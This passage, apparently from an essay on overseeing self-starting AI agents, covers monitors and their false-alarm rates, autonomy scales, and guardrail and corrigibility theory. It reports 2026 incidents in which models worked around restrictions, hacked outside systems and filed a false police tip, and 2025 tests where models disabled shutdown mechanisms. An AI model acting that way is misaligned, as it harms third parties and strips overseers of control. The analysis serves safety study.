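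Defenders of language agents can reply that agents can learn well through text. CoALA counts anything an agent writes to its long-term memory as learning, and Sumers and colleagues point out that this is cheaper and faster than changing a model's weights. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves working code as skills and reuses it when it is useful. Developers can also retrain a model on an agent's records, so keeping the weights frozen is a choice, made largely because of cost. As a general claim, then, it is false that language agents can't learn from their own work.

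A weaker version of the claim is defensible. A note helps only if the program retrieves it and the model acts on it, and in Menon and colleagues' simulation some models carried on as before when their instructions changed. Notes also store facts better than judgement. The owner's rule about Singapore fits on one line, but it is much harder to write down how to recognise the key findings in a set of results, a task at which Hong found the models weak. A new employee gets better at it over several months, mostly without writing anything down.

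The second reading therefore seems more accurate, but it doesn't give the older architectures an advantage. Soar's chunking mostly adds speed, and nobody outside Voss's company can check how well INSA learns. The continual learning that Sutton and Javed are working on would remove the difference if it worked in a language model.

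## How oversight changes when nobody prompts the system

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Timeliness suffers most when no person starts the work. The owner of the overnight calendar agent, for example, learned at 7:30 a.m. what it had done at 2 a.m. That delay hardly matters for a moved phone call.

### What a prompt gives an overseer

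When the owner pastes in Tuesday's appointments and asks about clashes, she gets four safeguards. She knows a run has begun because she started it. She can compare the answer with the task she stated. She is sitting at the screen. The system stops once it has answered and does nothing more until she types again. Nobody designed these as safeguards, so it's easy to remove one without noticing.

If a timer starts the run, she needs a list of everything that can start the agent and who set up each trigger. She also needs a log of every run, including those that produced nothing. This is simple for a heartbeat every 30 minutes. It is harder if incoming email can start a run, because strangers can then trigger the agent, and harder still if the agent can set its own timers. Each timer should have an expiry date so that it doesn't keep starting runs after everyone has forgotten its purpose.

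An instruction like "keep my week in order" doesn't specify a task the user can check the result against. Before it acts, the agent can record which task it has chosen and which goal the task serves. The user can then check separately whether the task serves the goal and whether the actions carried out the task. For example, the agent might correctly clear her Thursday afternoon when she never wanted it cleared. This record may be inaccurate because the agent writes it. So she also needs a list of actions that no task may include, such as deleting appointments or writing to people outside the company, and software outside the model has to enforce it.

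When nobody is at the screen, the agent needs someone on call who can stop it, and a rule for what it does until that person answers. If it carries on unless told otherwise, silence counts as consent, even when the person on call is asleep. But an agent that always waits is useless for anything urgent. It makes more sense to set the rule for each action. The agent can move an internal call, because the owner can move it back, but it should wait before cancelling an appointment that took six weeks to get.

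The natural end is the easiest to replace in principle. A designer can cap the time, money and number of actions for each run, and make the goal expire unless the owner renews it. Whether a system has any incentive to resist these limits is a separate problem.

### Before, during and after

People can check an agent's work before it acts, while it is acting or afterwards.

Approval before action is the strictest form of oversight. For its browser extension, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's proposed actions before approving them, especially on new websites, and it prohibits a few actions outright, including stock trading. Approval can prevent harm altogether, but it depends on a person who is absent when the system runs unprompted. It also scales badly. If a company has a thousand agents that each run every 30 minutes, and one run in 50 proposes a change, that makes 960 requests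 a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would fill an employee's eight-hour day, and the employee would soon start approving requests without reading them.

Software, rather than a person, usually monitors the system during a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. If it flags any of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is similar to a person refusing to approve the action, except that the person finds out afterwards. Such a classifier covers only the kinds of trouble its developers thought of.

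Reviewing a system's actions afterwards can be the most thorough form of oversight, since reviewers have the whole record and know how things turned out. But it can't prevent the first harm, and it becomes less useful the longer reviewers wait.

The choice between blocking an action and monitoring it after the fact should depend mainly on whether somebody can undo it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes blocking from monitoring after the fact, and reversible threats from irreversible ones.

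### The arithmetic of alerts

A thousand agents that wake every 30 minutes make 48,000 self-started runs a day. Suppose that one run in a thousand needs a person's attention, and that a monitor catches 90% of those but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless runs. Of the 48 runs that need attention, the monitor flags about 43 and misses about 5. It also flags about 480 of the 47,952 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

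$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8.3\%$$

Here p is the share of runs that need attention, r is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the false alarm rate. About eleven of every twelve alerts are false, although the monitor is right about 99% of the time. These rates are invented, so they are worth varying. The last column assumes five minutes per alert.

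| Monitor and conditions | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Missed | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 43 | 480 | 8% | 5 | 44 |
| Catches 99% instead of 90% | 48 | 480 | 9% | Fewer than 1 | 44 |
| False alarms on 0.1% instead of 1% | 43 | 48 | 47% | 5 | 8 |
| Trouble in 1 run in 10,000 | 4 | 480 | 1% | Fewer than 1 | 40 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold reduces the checking from more than five full-time jobs to one, while catching more of the real cases doesn't reduce it. But developers can usually lower a given monitor's false alarm rate only by making it less sensitive, and five missed runs a day already add up to about 1,750 a year. The last row shows another problem. As agents behave better, reviewers spend a larger share of their time on false alarms and find it harder to stay alert.

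The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to run the model less often. False alarms rise in proportion to the number of runs, so a program that calls the model only when a job is due, as OpenClaw's does, avoids many of them.

A second monitor can also check the first one's alerts. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it searched old records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained another incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

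Reading the 9.2 million at five minutes each would have taken people more than 400 working years, so using a model was the only practical choice. But a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, or from the agent. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most troubling of its incidents, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

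### How much autonomy people grant

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues rank agents by how much control the model has over the steps a program takes. They adapted the scale from their colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The last column of the table applies the scale to the calendar.

| Level | What the model controls | Calendar example |
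|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The program prints the model's summary of Tuesday |
| Router | Which of the programmer's paths to take | The model picks "clash" or "no clash", and the program sends the matching message |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | The model chooses which appointment to move, and where |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | The model checks, moves and checks again until the clashes are gone |
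| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | The model writes a new program that reschedules the whole office |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, presents another scale from 2025, with five levels based on the user's role instead. The user is an operator at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can watch and use an emergency stop but does little else. This scale is more useful for oversight because it describes what a person still has to do.

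Neither scale accounts for who or what starts the run. The calendar agent is a multi-step agent on the first scale whether its owner or a timer starts it. Mitchell and colleagues list "proactivity", the amount of goal-directed behaviour without direct specification from a user, as a feature of agents separate from the scale.

Data on actual use also cover long runs better than self-started ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

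As people get used to an agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions to monitoring them. That may be reasonable for a programmer who is at her desk and can see the work going wrong. But when an agent runs at night, dropping approval leaves only whatever monitoring software is in place.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top of their scale. They collected statements about agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then examined how these benefits and harms change as the model gets more control. For some values, both increase. A more autonomous agent can save more time, for instance, but can also make a long chain of errors that takes hours to untangle. For privacy, safety and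 security, they conclude that the risks only grow.

Before the last level, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can prevent dangerous actions, for example by blocking contact with third parties. At the last level, the agent writes and runs its own code, so it could create ways to act that developers didn't foresee, and might override the limits people set. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

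Mitchell and colleagues answer two objections to a ban on fully autonomous systems. Some researchers think such systems would help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Others expect AGI to be fully autonomous by nature, in which case a ban would rule it out. They reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should still keep some control of it.

A harder objection is that Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways. Their sample code for the top level takes a user's request, turns it into a program and runs it. By that standard Codex is already fully autonomous, even with a programmer watching. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes a coding agent confined to a sealed test machine. The second definition is much better, but it makes the argument depend on the constraints rather than the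 code. Under that definition, the paper's advice is to avoid building agents that can remove their own limits, which few people would dispute. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the term for AI that can develop its own objectives. That is close to requiring a self-chosen goal, and hardly any current agent would qualify.

Harm also depends on what an agent is allowed to access. A third-level system that can empty a bank account is more dangerous than a fifth-level system that can't access anything. Mitchell and colleagues also use the bank account example, but their scale doesn't measure permissions.

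A human in the loop may not help much. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching, and that people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for having independent sources and enough time to compare them, but an employee with 960 approvals to get through has neither.

I do not count the growth in useful agents since early 2025 as a refutation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a critic's list in which Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic.

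 Claude does that work under human supervision, which is the arrangement that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

### The incidents of 2026

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

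The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The model clearly chose this task itself, although people had set up the run. The case also shows why a stated task matters so much. The instruction was to invent tasks and do them, and the model did, so a reviewer comparing the result with the instruction would have found nothing wrong. The tip would have counted as a failure only under a separate rule, such as "submit nothing to a real organisation".

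Two days after that call to the police, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider set of cases. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and exceeded the limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic said that in most cases, when Claude couldn't complete a task, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

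The security tests produced more serious results. Anthropic's search found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In one, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one incident, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, so an agent's means of ending its own task deserves as much attention as human shutdown controls.

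Similar problems arose in external testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models.

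Anthropic's four incidents are evidence about long runs that nobody was watching. None of them began with an agent waking itself, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had believed that its targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that its behaviour had been reckless. The company's first review got an important part of the explanation wrong, even with a full record and plenty of time.

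All of these were language-model agents, and some of the lessons apply only to them. The tendency to work around restrictions presumably comes from how developers train such models, and a Soar agent with no rule for filling in police forms would never fill one in. The alert arithmetic applies to any design, because it depends only on the number of runs and the monitor's error rates. Any design also needs limits on what a self-chosen task may include, for instance when a robot practises skills it invented. If a system keeps learning after release, reviews of it would go out of date.

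### Who checks the overseer

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* rates the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The post also notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed earlier, in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. A monitor produces no alerts if it has stopped working or if there is nothing to detect. An operator can tell which is the case by planting a few harmless fake incidents each day and checking that they set off the alarm.

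In the evaluation group METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

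Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

They agree that the risk is low because they think the models can't yet do enough damage. If they're right, the risk will rise as the models improve, unless oversight improves as well.

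### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article doesn't generally require approval before each action, so a run that the system starts itself can be lawful. The main exception is identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

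These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported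 that some lawyers think the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

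The EU's AI Act is poorly suited to systems that choose their own tasks. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software intended to help police assess evidence can be high-risk. A general web-browsing agent normally isn't, even if it gives itself a task on a police website. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines in terms of human behaviour and interaction with other systems. A lawyer could argue that a police website is another system, but it would still be odd to call the Philadelphia tip misuse when nobody used the model for that purpose.

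Regulators could avoid this problem by asking what an agent can do as well as what it is for. A provider can list an agent's tools and permissions in advance, even if it can't list the tasks. A regulator would have learned more about the Philadelphia agent from "Can submit forms to any public website" than from any statement of purpose.

Liability avoids the problem in another way, because it depends on what happened and who was harmed. The law has long held keepers of dangerous animals liable on this basis, regardless of what they intended the animal to do. The US draft would still leave some hard cases, such as how to divide the blame between a developer and an owner who wrote "keep my week in order" and gave the agent access to everything. Liability also works only if the injured party can find out who was responsible. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records for 81 days, and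 learned where it came from only because Anthropic told them.

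## Goals, limits and shutdown

Logs, spending caps and liability all restrain a system from outside. Yann LeCun would put the most important limits inside it, as terms in the objective that its planner minimises. If that worked, it would matter much less whether anyone was supervising when a run began, because the planner itself would reject harmful plans.

For this to work, the objective has to heavily penalize everything people would want to rule out, including things nobody thought to mention. The planner also has to estimate that penalty correctly for the plans it picks. Either could fail, so people need to be able to stop the system, but the objective may give the system a reason to prevent them from doing so.

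### Safe by construction

LeCun (2022) defines the cost of a state s as a weighted sum of hard-wired terms, IC, and terms that the critic learns, TC:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

In the office delivery robot, one hard-wired term might measure how late the parcels are, and another how hard the robot is pushing against somebody. The second is a guardrail cost, which penalises a forbidden outcome. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) describes guardrails as immutable terms that ensure safety. The planner minimises the guardrail costs together with the task cost.

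An agent's training objective needs some term for safety. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, agents trained only to do the task scored well but broke the safety limits, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

Developers make language models safer by fine-tuning them (extra training on how to respond). In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls instead for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his reply to Yoshua Bengio, who would rather build AI without goals. In it, LeCun calls language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. His own system would have objectives, but "by construction" it could pursue them only within its guardrails.

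He has a point that fine-tuning works best in situations that resemble the training. But a guardrail cost is part of every search, so the planner applies it even to unfamiliar plans.

It's less clear what the guardrails would be. In 2025, Crest Africa reported that LeCun considered "submission to humans" and "empathy" essential, along with simpler rules such as "don't run people over". Engineers can largely implement that last rule with a distance sensor and a speed limit. But nobody has a formula for empathy, and "submission" requires specifying whom to obey when two people disagree.

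LeCun nevertheless isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The headline is slightly off, because in the article "zero concerns" refers to the year's incidents with rogue agents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. LeCun blamed poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

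He may well be right about the sandboxes. But if an agent does exactly what it was asked and still breaks into another company, its instructions were incomplete, and his own design depends on people giving complete instructions.

Later that month, LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, as Park (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also expects AI to improve gradually, with no sudden arrival of a superhuman system. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records a similar comparison with aviation, where careful engineering and regulation keep the risk low. Those are good reasons to think that people could make AI safer over time. But airliners became safe through decades of crash investigations and grounded fleets, rather than by construction, and that process was easier because an aeroplane has no reason to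 avoid being grounded.

### A harmful plan that looks cheap

Suppose the delivery robot can take two routes to Ana's door. Plan A goes around the lobby and makes the parcel late, for a task cost of 5. Plan B cuts through the lobby, for a task cost of 1, but the robot will hit a child standing behind a pillar, which counts as a harm of 1. The designer has given harm a weight of 100. The camera can't see the child, so the world model predicts a harm of only 0.02 for Plan B.

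| Plan | Task cost | Predicted harm | Predicted total | True harm | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, around the lobby | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B, through the lobby | 1 | 0.02 | 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3 | 1 | 1 + 100 × 1 = 101 |

The planner picks B. It has worked as designed, but the design can guarantee only that it applies the guardrail and finds the lowest predicted cost.

A larger penalty helps only up to a point. With a weight above 200, the planner would choose A. But if the world model had predicted a harm of 0.002, the weight would have to exceed 2,000, and if it had predicted none, no weight would be enough. Large weights also magnify false alarms. At 2,000, a safe shortcut with a predicted harm of 0.003 would score 7, so the robot would go the long way round almost everywhere.

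The 0.02 could also be a correct probability, if a child is behind the pillar on one trip in 50. Plan B's expected cost really is 3 in that case, and the planner is following the designer's weights, although a thousand such trips would injure about 20 people. A weighted sum allows harm to be traded against other goals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a limit on average cost can permit a small number of severe violations. A rule that rejects every plan with a predicted harm above 0.01 would be closer to LeCun's claim that the system "must" abide by its guardrails, but it would still depend on the prediction.

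Searching through many plans makes prediction errors more dangerous. Suppose the world model correctly recognises 99.9% of dangerous shortcuts, and the planner considers 800 of them, which is how many candidates V-JEPA 2-AC sampled in each round. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous shortcut looks safe is:

$$1 - 0.999^{800} \approx 55\%$$

The planner is then likely to choose that plan, because it looks quick and harmless. Wang and colleagues describe this as a selection effect and distinguish it from encountering an unfamiliar situation. LeCun's planner could be more prone to this effect than one that samples at random, because it can follow the slope of the predicted cost directly towards an error.

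A robot with the wrong objective could injure the child even if all its predictions were correct. Suppose the guardrail measures only the force of collisions, and the robot startles her into the path of a cleaning machine. The robot touches nobody, so the guardrail cost is zero. Somebody would have to rewrite the guardrail, because more training data could improve only the world model's predictions.

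The critic, which covers what happens after the few steps that the planner simulates, can also learn the wrong thing. LeCun's simplest way to train the critic is to minimise the squared gap between its estimate now and the intrinsic cost a time δ later:

$$\left\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \right\|^2$$

If the robot has crossed the lobby 500 times without an accident, the critic learns to give lobbies a low estimate, which may stay low on the day of a school visit. LeCun would also let the critic train on states that the world model only predicted. An error in the world model could therefore pass into the critic and remain there after engineers fixed the world model.

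These failures need different repairs, so it matters which one occurred. Wang and colleagues warn that engineers may otherwise blame an inaccurate world model when the problem is a missing safety objective. To handle wrong predictions, *JEPA-Shield* (2026) proposes allowing for prediction error before accepting a plan. If predictions in earlier tests had understated harm in the lobby by up to 0.05, the planner could count B's harm as 0.07. B's cost would then be 8, and the robot would go around. A margin like this covers errors about as large as those in the tests, but it wouldn't protect a child the camera misses altogether.

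Another weakness of LeCun's 2022 formula is that the configurator can adjust the weights on the hard-wired terms, even though the terms themselves never change. If it lowered the weight on harm from 100 to 1, B's true cost would be 2, and the planner would choose B even with a perfect world model. The guardrails in the 2023 slides would presumably need fixed weights as well.

According to the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost must be closed even to "external modifications", to prevent drift towards bad behaviour. But this would also stop an engineer from correcting a bad guardrail while the robot was in use.

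### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has written the most detailed critique of the plan. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues that some of the drives LeCun suggests, including "hunger" (a low battery), "pain" (damage) and curiosity, would work against human control. For example, a capable robot that predicts its owner may not recharge it has a reason to secure a power source that doesn't depend on her.

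LeCun would balance these drives with social ones, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write the social drives as code, and he works through an obvious attempt. People watch video from the robot and score each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and engineers then freeze the network and build it into the intrinsic cost. The robot could then get an excellent score by keeping people drugged and grateful, or by playing itself videos with odd textures that fool the network.

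Byrnes identifies two places where learning could fail. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the robot has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for low-cost plans, and so tends to find ones wrongly scored as low-cost. Plan B has the same problem, but here the planner has a much larger set of plans to search.

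One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes granted that this might help the frozen network cope with new situations. But people would then have to label representations they can't easily read, and those representations would keep changing as the world model learned, while the network stayed fixed.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes an "altruism controller", a module that would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms and how much from things like power and resources. If the mix looked unusual for the situation, the robot would have to plan again. According to the post, the controller could fail and the robot might tamper with it, but most other approaches to safety also lack proof. A commenter wrote that they still had no idea, "not even vaguely",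 what code to write.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* is more hopeful. Since the robot plans explicitly, people could look at the states it intends to bring about and block a catastrophic plan before it acts. This is an important advantage if people can interpret the world model's states and training keeps the modules' functions separate. But the post notes that LeCun left the guardrail terms unspecified.

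Byrnes seems right on the central point. LeCun's architecture specifies where the guardrails go, but the system's safety depends on what they contain. LeCun partly concedes this. According to The Decoder, he told a panel that the alignment of a machine's morality will depend on how humans define its goals and guardrails. Byrnes's more alarming predictions, such as robots that deceive people to gain power, require a far more capable planner than the one that moved cups for Assran and colleagues. A limit on force and a rule about distance may be enough for a robot like theirs.

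### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid being stopped

Byrnes's battery example is one case of an older argument. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources unless designers counteracted this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that very different final goals can make the same intermediate steps useful. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gave the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even without a survival instinct or feelings about death, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off.

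It does need several other things:

- Its goal must depend on what happens after the stop. A robot that has finished its only delivery loses nothing by being off, but a persistent goal nearly always leaves something to lose.
- Its world model must include the stop and what follows from it. A planner that looks one arm movement ahead can't take a switch on the wall into account.
- It must have some way to make the stop less likely, at a lower cost than the stop itself.
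- Nobody else would do the job as well. If a second robot takes over the round, the parcels still arrive.
- Nothing else in the objective, such as a guardrail against interfering with people, outweighs the gain.

The result also depends on how the objective counts the time after the stop, and a designer who overlooks this could give the robot a reason either to stay on or to switch itself off. Suppose the robot's penalty for late parcels is 1 a minute while it is working and 2 a minute while nobody is delivering. Over the next hour, the penalty is 60 if the robot works and 120 if it is off, so it gains from any way of staying on that adds a penalty of less than 60. If the programmer's sum instead ends when the robot is off, being off adds no penalty and working still adds 60, so the robot has a reason to press its own switch.

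LeCun rejected this kind of worry in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, arguing that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, which humans got from evolution. This is a fair reply to stories about machines that crave power, but it doesn't rebut Omohundro's argument, which requires only a goal and a planner, both of which LeCun wants to build.

It is harder to say how widely the argument applies. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. Roughly, an agent can reach many outcomes if it stays on but only one if it is switched off. If there are four possible final outcomes and only one is "off", a goal chosen at random favours "off" a quarter of the time.

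The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also started from random desires in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024) and got a weaker result. He found a bias towards preserving one's desires and towards keeping options open, but not towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

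Nobody chooses a robot's goals at random, so we can infer little about any particular robot from either result. Its owner can learn more by checking the five conditions. The calendar agent on a timer could meet most of them, because it has a persistent goal, its model was trained on a great deal of text about computers being switched off, and it may have access to its own settings.

### The off-switch game

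If a system's objective is to do what people want, but it isn't sure what that is, it might let them stop it because doing so serves that objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed this case in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off.

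Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who makes the wrong decision with probability e, good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e:

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 \;-\; 0.4 \times e \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

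If the person never errs, deferring is worth 6. The robot should defer rather than act as long as the person's chance of being wrong, e, is below 0.4, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it went ahead.

This reason for deferring weakens as the robot becomes more confident. The table assumes that the person is wrong 5% of the time.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
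|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Tie |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 9.5 | Act |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking a person, and it loses something whenever the person might be wrong. This is fine if its confidence is justified, but the same calculation applies when it is mistaken, which is when people most need the off switch. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that mistaken assumptions about what people value can remove the incentive to obey. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024) found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person may avoid being switched off when each has information the other lacks.

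LeCun's planner has a fixed objective, so it is in effect always certain about what it should value. Deferring to a person could therefore correct its wrong predictions but not a wrong objective. If somebody reaches for the switch as the robot enters the lobby, a well-designed planner might treat that as evidence about the world, for example that there's a child behind the pillar, and stop. But it couldn't treat the gesture as evidence that its guardrail was badly written.

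### Corrigibility

Other researchers have looked for designs that would accept being stopped even when confident. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the usual reasons to resist. One approach in the paper, which builds on work by Stuart Armstrong, compensates the robot for being switched off. If carrying on is worth 50 to the robot and being off is worth 0, its designers add a bonus of 50 whenever somebody presses the off switch, so the robot gains nothing by preventing the press.

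Unfortunately, the robot also has no reason to put any effort into keeping the switch working. The bonus has to be exactly right, too. If it were 60, the robot would gain 10 whenever somebody switched it off, so it might frighten people into doing so.

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that this difficulty is quite general. Agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. More patient agents will sacrifice more. This is a problem for systems with persistent goals, since they are useful largely because they are patient.

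Thornley proposes giving up one of those conditions. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer delivering six parcels in an hour to delivering five in an hour, but have no preference between an hour's run and a ten-minute one. With some further conditions, such an agent wouldn't deliver fewer parcels in order to change when people switch it off. In a 2024 experiment, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose between run lengths roughly at random while still pursuing their goals effectively within each length. This is a promising start, but a grid world offers few ways to interfere with a switch, and a robot that has no preference about how long it runs might also do little to avoid breaking down.

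### What models did when told they would be shut down

In 2025, two groups tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the measured rates are out of date, but the argument over what those rates mean is still relevant.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. Palisade had told the models to allow this. In 100 runs each, OpenAI's codex-mini disabled the shutdown mechanism 12 times, o3 7 times and o4-mini once. Without the instruction to allow shutdown, the models disabled the mechanism more often.

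Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the models both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the two researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. On this reading, the models had badly resolved a conflict between two instructions, and their resistance need not mean that they valued their own survival.

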